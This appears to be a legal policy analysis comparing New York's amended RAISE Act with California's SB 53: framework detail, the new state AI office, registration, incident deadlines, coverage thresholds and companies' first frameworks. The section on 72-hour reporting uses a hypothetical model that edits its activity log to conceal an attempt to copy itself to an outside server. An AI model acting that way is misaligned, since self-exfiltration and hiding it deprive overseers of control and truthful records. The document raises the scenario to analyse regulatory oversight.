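The sponsors improved the governor's offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, required developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, and won a new state office to oversee the law. They did not win back the deployment ban. City & State reported that developers would instead have to provide a warning in their safety plans, but the enacted text does not require one. The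 closest substitute is the duty to summarize test results in a transparency report.

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In her approval memorandum, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed with the legislature on "certain clarifications". These included a requirement to publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria.

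The memorandum understates the change. The June text already required developers to publish a protocol, so only the standardized list of subjects was new. That list makes the required contents more specific, but it removes the question of what an unreasonable risk is rather than clarifying it. Gounardes still called the outcome "an enormous win" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

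Legislators introduced the promised amendment in January 2026 as S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the year's laws. It repealed the original article and replaced it with the new one.

The original bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. On a literal reading, the June text was therefore in force for about a week. The amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027, so Berman and Oberfield's advice that enforcement would begin in the spring is out of date.

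### The two texts compared

| Change | June 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Dropped | Duty to implement appropriate safeguards | Only the safeguards that the developer's own framework promises |
| Dropped | Protections must "appropriately reduce" risk | Framework must describe how the developer handles listed subjects |
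| Dropped | Test records detailed enough for replication | Public summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Dropped | Attorney general may see the protocol with few redactions | No equivalent right |
| Dropped | Attorney general may seek an injunction under the act | Act provides only for civil penalties |
| Dropped | Coverage depends on training cost and includes some distilled models | Heaviest duties depend on revenue |
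| Kept | Published safety document, with redactions | Same, under the name "frontier AI framework" |
| Kept | Annual review | Same, with a published justification for material changes |
| Kept | 72 hours to report an incident | Same deadline, but a narrower definition of an incident |
| Reduced | Penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Added | "Implement" only | "Implement" and "comply with" |
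| Added | Misstatements must be knowing | No knowledge required, but an exemption for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Added | No transparency report | A report for each new or substantially modified model |
| Added | No separate reports on internal use | Regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Added | No dedicated office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

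### A uniform rule or a limit on release

The best argument for the rewrite is that California and New York can together set a national standard that neither could set alone. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, told WSKG that every major technology company operates in both states, so matching laws would create "a de facto national standard". Companies could then build one compliance program around one set of definitions. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the clearer expectations for companies working across state lines in the absence of federal action. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support, Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Agreement between two large states may also give Congress a tested model to copy.

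Without the rewrite, developers would have faced duplication. The threshold for catastrophe would have been 100 deaths in New York and more than 50 in California, and some thefts of model weights would have been reportable in New York but not in California. But a company could have complied with both laws by following the stricter rule on each point. The goal of uniformity therefore better explains why New York might borrow California's definitions and deadlines than why it had to drop the ban.

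One objection to the rewrite is that copying California's law adds little. SB 53 already binds the largest developers wherever their customers are, so Lapowsky called replicating it in New York "largely redundant", apart from giving a second attorney general the power to punish violations. One of her sources saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it. The sponsors later won changes that make that judgment too harsh for the final version, but none of those changes limits what a company may release.

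In his tobacco comparison, Bores complained that the companies hid what they knew and kept selling the product. New York's replacement law addresses the concealment by requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and prohibiting false statements about the danger. But it lost the rule Bores wanted against releasing a model when the company's own tests show an unreasonable risk. The final law leaves that decision to the developer.

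The ban's vagueness was a good reason to narrow it, but not necessarily to delete it. Legislators could have prohibited release only when a model crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own framework and the promised safeguards had failed their tests. Companies would then have had advance notice, and courts would not have had to define an unreasonable risk from scratch.

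## Where the amended New York act differs from California's

New York copied most of its final law from California, but the two laws differ in how fully a developer must describe its practices, what it must send to the state, and whether an agency can ask for more.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while section 1421 of New York's General Business Law, as the State Senate printed it, requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

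Law firms' summaries tend to miss this change. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws mandate "identical" frameworks and transparency reports. The ten subjects and the transparency reports are the same, but the laws differ in how fully the framework must describe each subject. Davis Polk writes that both laws require frameworks explaining the developer's "approach", which is the term California's law uses. A company that relied on either summary might reuse its California framework in New York without checking whether it was detailed enough.

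The difference is easier to see in an example. Suppose a company's framework contained this invented paragraph:

> We set thresholds for biological risk on the advice of outside experts. Before each major release, our safety team uses a range of recognized evaluations to test whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, we apply safeguards proportionate to the risk, and senior leaders review them before release.

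This is probably enough for California, because the company has described its approach to setting thresholds, testing, and choosing and reviewing safeguards. To challenge it, the attorney general would have to argue that the paragraph has too little detail to count as a documented protocol, or that "approaches" should be read more strictly in light of the act's purposes.

New York's attorney general would have a much easier case. The paragraph gives no detail about several parts of how the company handles the risk: what a model has to be able to do to reach the threshold, which tests the team runs, what the safeguards are, and whether senior leaders can release the model anyway.

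A more detailed version might define the threshold as the point at which volunteers with no laboratory training complete twice as many steps of a virology task with the model as with a search engine. It might also say that an outside laboratory runs the comparison with 60 volunteers and that the company then blocks requests about 14 listed techniques. It might require the head of safety to confirm before release that the filters work.

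The detailed version is also much easier to break. If the laboratory recruited only 30 volunteers, the company would have failed to comply with its framework, whereas almost any testing would be consistent with "a range of recognized evaluations". New York's wording therefore matters mainly because both states also require developers to do what they have written. Unless a company publishes a separate framework for each state, California can also enforce the specific promises the company makes to satisfy New York.

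A company could still describe a poor method in detail. If its only test were one employee asking ten questions, it could list the questions and state the passing score. But New York's wording makes some very short answers harder to defend. "We do not use third parties" may describe an approach to outside assessment, but it hardly describes in detail how the company handles it.

A court could reasonably give New York's change in wording a lot of weight. The state's legislators started from a draft taken almost entirely from SB 53 and negotiated different words, and courts usually presume that such a change has a purpose. California's legislators, by contrast, had deleted "in specific detail" from their own bill.

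In everyday speech, "approach" and "handle" can mean much the same thing, so most of the difference probably comes from "in detail". But neither act specifies how much detail is enough. Borgia, quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, sees many similarities between a frontier AI framework and a system security plan, but says the framework emphasizes assessing and mitigating risk more. A system security plan normally explains how an organization carries out each of its security controls. If New York expected something similar, the invented paragraph would fall well short. No court has ruled on either state's wording, and New York's is not yet in force.

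### An office that can make rules

Under California's law, developers send their confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, they will deal with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

Section 1429 lets this office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", a power Davis Polk lists among the notable differences from California. The office could use it to settle questions the statute leaves open. For example, it could say that a detailed description of a threshold must identify the test and the result that counts as reaching it, or explain when a company is using a model "extensively" inside its own business. Developers in California have to interpret such terms themselves until a court or the legislature clarifies them.

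Under the section, the office also "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would facilitate safety and transparency. Its examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office.

Filing with the office would give the state a dated copy of each version of a document that is already public online. Those copies would help in a dispute over what a company had promised if it later changed its website. A filing rule might also reach material that the company had redacted. The act lets a developer redact a document when it "publishes" it, and section 1429 does not specify whether the office could ask for the full text. If it could, New York would recover part of the access that the June 2025 bill gave the attorney general.

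Developers would have reasons to resist such a rule. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's public-records law, but not frameworks. A company that handed over an unredacted framework would have to rely on that law's general exemptions to keep its trade secrets private. Developers could also argue that the power to "consider" a requirement does not include the power to impose one, though the office could reply that its general rulemaking power allows it to do so.

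The office probably cannot require particular safeguards. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the governor said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Section 1429 is a weak basis for that because the additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication. The office could perhaps make companies disclose whether they have a way to shut a model down, but requiring them to build one would probably take a new law.

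### The office in late 2026

Hochul announced the office as a body to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws in general, not just the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect, though it may also be able to draw on the department's existing staff.

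Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. The office has also issued guidance on filing dates. National Law Review's compliance guide, published later that month, relies on this guidance and mentions no regulations under section 1429. It describes the act as legislators amended it in March, with no later changes.

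Hochul has opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, supported by $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the center will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This help could give the office technical expertise that a financial regulator might lack.

The RAISE Act does not mention the center or give it a right to examine anyone's models. The center can read published frameworks and test publicly available models, but it would need a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased one. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will go further than either state's law by requiring outside audits.

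### The disclosure statement

California has no register of large frontier developers. In New York, section 1428 says that no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement must include

- every name under which the company does business;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
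- its major owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving the state's inquiries.

The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies than for public ones. A privately or closely held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of 50% or more. A private company with five investors holding 10% each would therefore have to name all five, but would no longer have to name any of them if it went public and they kept their stakes.

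A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information it reported changes materially. For a private company, a new investor with a 6% stake would probably count as a material change.

The department will divide the cost of administering the act among the large developers in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers registered, equal shares would be $2 million each, while under shares based on revenue the biggest companies would pay most of the total. The office will presumably have to choose a formula before it sends the first invoices.

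Section 1428 resembles a licensing requirement because a company may not operate a model in New York until it has filed a statement. But the office has no express power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that files accurate information and pays on time meets the condition even if its safeguards are weak. The section therefore does not replace the deployment ban that legislators gave up.

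New York's filing requirement is useful mainly because it shows which developers are covered. New York's office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so journalists and officials can ask why a well-known AI company is missing. In California, a company that decides it is below the computing power threshold can publish nothing, and the public may never learn that it made this judgment. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is a frontier developer, because they do not know how much computing power it used to train a model.

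The act requires this list to omit the contact details but does not say whether it will include the owners. The Paypers also reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, although a spokesperson declined to explain how. The act provides for a daily civil penalty after notice and a hearing.

### Reports on internal use

New York kept California's duty to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but a developer that prefers another reasonable schedule must request it and get the New York office's agreement. California requires only that the developer inform the Office of Emergency Services in writing. A company that wanted to report once a year could therefore write to California to say so, and the state would have to argue that a year was unreasonable. In New York, the company would have to keep reporting every quarter until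 the office approved the change. The office could refuse if, for instance, the company had just given its models much more freedom to run experiments without supervision.

Under the department's guidance, New York's summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. The act's first full quarter ends on 31 March 2027, so that quarter's summaries would be due by 30 April.

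This schedule does not set how often a company must assess its models. Both acts require a summary of "any assessment", so a company that carried out none during a quarter might have nothing to summarize. The required frequency depends on the company's own framework, which is another reason New York's requirement for detail could matter. The office will struggle to show that a company missed an assessment if its framework commits it only to assessing internal risks "regularly", but a quarter without assessments would be a clear violation if the commitment is "every month".

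New York's confidentiality clause contains what looks like a drafting error. It exempts internal-use assessments submitted under section 1421 from the public-records law, but section 1422 contains the duty to submit them. In California the duty is in the same section as the framework requirement, so New York's drafters probably moved the paragraph and forgot to correct the reference. A court would likely apply the exemption anyway, since the act elsewhere directs the office to keep these submissions confidential and limit who can see them.

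The office may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state attorney general. The act does not limit this sharing to agencies in New York. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. This would build on the office's position within a financial agency and could give smaller states information they have no law to demand.

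A secure channel would protect the reports from hackers but not necessarily from public-records requests. Under New York's act, reports the office passes on remain exempt under New York's records law. But another state's agency would have to apply its own state's law to a journalist's request, so New York would need to check that law before sending anything sensitive.

### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

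New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has.

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, engineers find that a model has altered its own activity log to hide an attempt to copy itself to an outside server. On 19 March, company investigators conclude that this was a critical safety incident. If the engineers already had enough evidence on 1 March for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, the New York deadline for reporting it would be 9 a.m. on 4 March. In California, the company might argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and so had until 3 April to report it. Even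 if a court decided that the company discovered the incident on 1 March, the deadline would be 16 March.

New York's wording makes it harder to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. The company could still dispute whether the log alone was enough, perhaps because a software fault might have produced the same entries. That dispute would be about what the company knew rather than when it finished investigating.

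An early report gives officials a better chance to act while an incident is still under way. It will often be incomplete, since a company may not understand within three days why a model behaved as it did. At that stage, New York requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more, but does not have to. The office could instead use section 1429 to require information after an incident.

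New York also copied California's 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious injury. According to Infobae, the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. A company might think that one call to the police satisfied both, because New York's text makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule.

New York sets a shorter reporting deadline but uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not make more events reportable. That definition excludes a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

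A future federal rule might not give developers a single deadline for both states. New York's office can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter. A ten-day federal deadline would be shorter than California's, but New York's office could hardly call it equivalent to 72 hours. Developers might then follow the federal rule in California while still sending New York a separate, earlier report.

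### Whistleblowers and liberal construction

SB 53 added a chapter of whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code, and the amended RAISE Act has no equivalent. The California chapter prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

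Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already prohibits retaliation against workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The RAISE Act preserves rights under other laws, so an engineer who told the state that her company had skipped a promised test could still rely on section 740. Unlike California, New York does not require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. This could matter because many violations of a framework would be visible only to employees. For example, outsiders usually cannot tell when a company has stopped running the monthly tests it promised.

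New York also left out California's instruction that courts construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. In a dispute over the invented paragraph on biological risk, California's attorney general could cite that instruction to argue that a vague description defeats the act's purpose. New York's attorney general would have to rely on the words "in detail" and on the legislature's finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary. Courts sometimes give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, so a developer in New York could argue that any doubt about how much detail is enough should count in its favor. The office could weaken that argument by adopting a rule specifying what a detailed description must contain.

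## Which developers must publish a framework

California and New York both require a framework from developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Whether a company meets these thresholds can depend on which operations and whose revenue it has to count.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns high scores. The base run alone is below the threshold, but SB 53 also counts this later training. The total is therefore 1.1 × 10^26, and the finished model is a frontier model.

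The company may have become a frontier developer much earlier. The definition includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If the company planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it was a frontier developer on the first day of the base run. If it decided to add reinforcement learning only after seeing the base model, it became one when that stage began.

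The threshold applies to each model, not to a company's total computing. If the company had instead made two versions of its base model, one for programming and one for medicine, and used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to further train each, it would still have used 1.1 × 10^26 operations overall. But each version's total would be only 9.5 × 10^25, so on the most natural reading neither would be a frontier model.

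Developers often use one model to write training text for another. The definition lists stages that the total "shall include", which leaves open whether the computing used to write that text also counts. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 for generating text would be over the threshold only if both count.

### Counting the revenue

A company with $300 million in revenue that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, but not a large one. It does not have to write a framework, summarize its risk assessments or register in New York. It must still publish a basic transparency report when it deploys the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, although the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

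A much smaller laboratory can count as large because its affiliates' revenue is added to its own. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so the revenue of parent and sister companies counts. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue therefore needs a framework if it belongs to a group that earns $4 billion, and a group cannot avoid the duty by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with few customers.

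Neither act defines "control". An investor with 80% of a laboratory's voting shares clearly has it, and one with 5% and no other rights almost certainly does not. It is harder to say whether an investor with 30% of the shares, two board seats and a veto over the budget has control. If that investor's revenue is in the billions, whether the laboratory needs a framework depends on whether the investor controls it.

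Passing $500 million in revenue mid-year has no immediate effect. If a company earned $350 million in 2025 and passes $500 million in July 2026, it remains below the threshold for the rest of 2026 because only its 2025 revenue counts. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. Neither act gives it a grace period, so it should have a framework ready to publish that day. If its revenue fell to $400 million in 2027, the duty would end on 1 January 2028.

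This delay could matter for a company that grows very quickly. A company that earned $100 million last year and is on course for $5 billion this year would not have to publish a framework until January, no matter how capable its models are.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Whether a firm that fine-tunes another developer's model is itself a frontier developer depends on whether the original training counts toward the firm's computing total. For example, a firm might download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and fine-tune it to answer tax questions. The original developer might have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the firm 10^23, less than a thousandth as much.

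Under one reading, all the compute that went into the model counts. The definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run" and does not expressly require the same company to have carried it out. That would put the tax model's total just over 1.2 × 10^26, so the firm would have trained a frontier model. California's instruction to construe the act liberally gives this reading some support.

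The other reading counts only the firm's own computing. A frontier developer is someone who trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the tax firm used only 10^23 operations, too few to pass it. This reading fits the text better, since the quoted words would add little if inherited computing counted. It also fits the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The first reading would require a student who fine-tuned a large open model and posted it online to publish a transparency report under California's law.

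The two readings give different answers in the first two of these cases:

| Original developer's operations | Fine-tuner's operations | Fine-tuner's status if all computing counts | Fine-tuner's status if only its own counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^23 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | Not a frontier developer |
| 8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

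If the original developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tuner adds 3 × 10^25, the finished model may be over the threshold. Under the narrower reading, nobody would owe a report on it, because neither company used 10^26 operations itself. Two affiliates could try to avoid the report by dividing the training between them, because the definitions combine affiliates' revenue but not their computing. A court would probably be skeptical of such an arrangement.

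Lawfare (2025), a legal-affairs publication, urged California officials to clarify terms such as "frontier model" before the state's new AI laws took effect. But SB 53 does not authorize any agency to make rules about its definitions. New York's new AI office could use its general rulemaking power to decide whose computing counts under the RAISE Act.

### Which companies are probably covered

Neither act requires a developer to disclose how much computing power it used. The amount is not among the ten subjects a framework must cover or the items listed for a transparency report, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

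A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a language model is to multiply its active parameters (those it uses at a time) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) it trained on, and then by six. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If it actually had 350 billion active parameters, the total would be 8.4 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold before counting any reinforcement learning. Developers of closed models often publish neither number, so an estimate close to the threshold cannot show whether a company is covered.

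The way companies and officials have treated the laws is better evidence of which developers are covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called Anthropic "a frontier model developer", and Anthropic describes SB 53 as making its existing disclosures mandatory. xAI published a framework two days before SB 53 took effect. Infobae's article on New York's rules names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that will have to report incidents. Google and Meta are far above the revenue threshold, so whether they are covered depends only on whether their models meet the computing threshold.

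A model's reputation is less reliable evidence. The Assembly committee named OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models, using the term for the most advanced models in general. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reports that V3, the base model for R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. To reach the threshold, R1's further training would have needed almost thirty times as much computing as V3's, so R1 was almost certainly not a frontier model under either act. This estimate does not apply to DeepSeek's newer models.

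### Developers in other states and countries

Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that SB 53 has no clause limiting it to companies in California. The law defines a frontier developer by what the developer has trained, so on its face it could apply to a company in Paris or Beijing.

California would still need a court with authority over the company. Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear a case against a defendant only if it has enough connection with the state. A foreign developer that sells subscriptions to Californians probably has that connection. A developer that only posts free model weights online, where Californians happen to download them, has a better argument that it lacks the connection. Even if California won, it might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

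Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, say California and the federal government are the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers. They base California's ranking on the number of leading AI companies in the state, so its advantage is much weaker against developers abroad.

Section 1425 of the RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, limits the act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in ...". The location of the company's headquarters doesn't matter, so a Californian company could train a model in Texas and still come under the act when a customer in Buffalo starts using it. The clause mainly excludes models that a company uses only internally, with no New York staff or servers involved. California's act has no such limit, so a Californian company's California framework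 would still have to cover such a model.

The June 2025 text had the same territorial clause as the final law, so the governor's rewrite did not change New York's reach in this respect. MultiState, however, lists the clause as narrowing the final law.

### Universities and Empire AI

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. If a New York university trained a frontier model to study how deception develops during training, the act would not apply to that work. It would probably apply if the university then licensed the model to a bank for customer service.

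The original bill's exemption for research at accredited universities was not limited to New York, but the amended act adds the words "in New York state". A Massachusetts university that offered a frontier model to New Yorkers as part of a research project would therefore no longer be exempt.

The amended act also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a group of New York research institutions that share a state-backed computing center. Unlike the universities' exemption, this one is not limited to academic research. It covers the consortium and an associated institute but does not mention outside companies that might use the center's computers.

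SB 53 has no exemption for universities. A California university that trained and released a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report. It might also have to publish a framework if its tuition, grants and hospital income counted as gross revenue and came to more than $500 million. The cost of training a frontier model probably makes this unlikely for now.

### The cost and distillation tests New York dropped

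New York's original bill defined large developers by their spending on computing rather than their revenue. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The New York State Senate based the cost on the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of the final training run, so getting a discount or owning chips did not lower it. Failed experiments did not count toward the cost.

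A laboratory with billions from investors but no customers does not have to write a framework under the revenue test, because investment is not revenue, though the cost test would have covered it.

A cost test has a different weakness, since computing tends to get cheaper. If the price of a training run fell from $120 million to $60 million in two years, a company repeating it would no longer meet the threshold, although its model would be just as capable. A fixed threshold based only on operations would instead cover more companies over time, as more of them became able to afford that much computing.

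The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs to get similar capabilities. If the larger model met the main test, the smaller one counted as a frontier model once its own computing cost exceeded $5 million. The bill could therefore have covered a capable model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

But the distillation rule would not have applied to most start-ups. A company that spent $6 million distilling one model would have trained a frontier model, yet remained far below the $100 million in total spending needed to be a large developer. The rule would mainly have affected the smaller models of companies already covered.

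Under the final law, a large developer could use 2 × 10^25 operations to distill its best model into a cheaper one and release the new model without a transparency report. The definition adds computing only for modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a distilled model is usually a separate one, though the state could argue that the larger model's computing should count too.

### The case for and against the thresholds

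The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can usually apply it before training. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but a developer might not know whether its model met the threshold until it had built it. Capabilities also have to be measured with tests, and a developer that wanted to avoid the law could choose easy ones.

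Computing is also related to capability. The Assembly committee wrote that AI progress "owes mostly to" increasing the resources used for training, and that frontier models are therefore generally the ones that take the most computing. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the two thresholds together give SB 53 a clear and narrow scope for now, but thinks the definition of a frontier model could be better.

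A threshold based only on computing power can miss capable models. A legislative committee considered R1 one of the world's most advanced models, but its base model used about 3% of the computing power needed to meet the law's threshold. Distillation further weakens the link between computing power and capability, because it lets a developer transfer much of what one model has learned to another that takes far less computing power to train.

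The threshold may also eventually cover models that are no longer advanced. The Assembly committee cited a projection that some models would use roughly 100 times as much training computing by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The first figure implies growth of about 4.6 times a year. If a developer's largest run was a twentieth of the threshold and grew at that rate, the developer would pass the threshold in about two years, even if it remained well behind the leaders.

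Legislators added the revenue threshold to SB 53 for a different reason, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to a mid-2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They first set it at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million. Writing a framework takes specialist staff, and following it may require expensive outside tests, so there is a reasonable case for exempting small companies.

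That case is weaker for a company that can afford 10^26 operations. If two developers train equally dangerous models, and one earns $400 million and the other $600 million, only the second has to explain how it protects its model's weights from theft. Yet the first may have more cash if it has recently raised money from investors. A spending test, like the one New York dropped, would better measure whether a developer can afford to comply.

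The computing threshold is easier to defend as a temporary measure than the revenue threshold. It will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but replacing it with a threshold based on capability would require tests that both developers and the state accepted. Legislators could lower the revenue threshold, or add an alternative threshold based on money raised or spent, without first having to solve a technical problem.

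### California's review of the definitions

California's legislature expected the definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year afterward, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change three of them. The statute aims for "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to cover frontier developers that are "well-resourced".

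California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether a person can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply;
- how simple the test is;
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

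The threshold that is easiest to predict may not be the easiest to verify. A developer can predict fairly well how much computing power it will use, but outsiders often cannot verify the amount. They can check a public company's revenue in its accounts, but a private company may not publish accounts. Outsiders could verify the results of a capability test if they had access to the model, but such a test would be harder to apply before training.

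The department must also follow a federal definition if one exists and is consistent with the act's purposes, but it only has to consider foreign thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure.

The department accepted public comments through an online form and said it would review only those it received before 1 June 2026. In August, the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the State of California's list of agency reports showed the January deadline but no filed report.

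Neither threshold will change until the legislature passes another bill, because the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. Orrick is therefore too optimistic in presenting the review as a sign that the law "is designed to evolve" and in expecting the thresholds to keep pace with the technology.

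That bill may do much more than change the thresholds. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent safety testing, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, the recommendations would extend some duties to developers far below the current thresholds. They would also address Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a law covering only the largest models could overlook dangerous smaller ones.

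New York has no separate review of its definitions, but from 2028 its AI office must publish an annual report that includes any recommended updates to the act. If California changed its thresholds first, New York's would not change automatically, so a developer might need a framework in only one state until New York's legislature acted.

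## The first frameworks published under SB 53

The duty to publish a framework began on 1 January 2026. Anthropic and xAI had written new documents to meet it by then. Google DeepMind and Meta had frameworks on their websites that were older than the law, and both rewrote them in April. OpenAI published a document for regulators alongside its existing safety policy.

### Which document each company relies on

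Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It announced its Frontier Compliance Framework for the law on 19 December 2025. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

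OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California act. The same text serves as the company's public summary for the European Union's Code of Practice. When OpenAI announced the document, it wrote that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The new document may not have been OpenAI's statutory framework when the duty began. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it was complying and blamed ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. This suggests, but does not prove, that the Preparedness Framework was then its framework under the act.

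xAI uses a single document. In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI wrote that the text complies with SB 53, and it did not mention a separate voluntary policy.

Google and Meta are harder to classify. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the act, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. A team member at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, concluded in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that Google did not appear to have created a separate compliance framework.

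Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, does not name SB 53 in its scope or change log, but several of its provisions closely follow the act. Meta counts a model as frontier AI if training it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took at least 10^26 operations. Meta also commits to explaining redactions and justifying changes to the framework.

The missing label probably doesn't matter much. If a large frontier developer has published only one framework, it can hardly deny that this is the one the law requires, because it would be admitting that it hadn't published the required framework.

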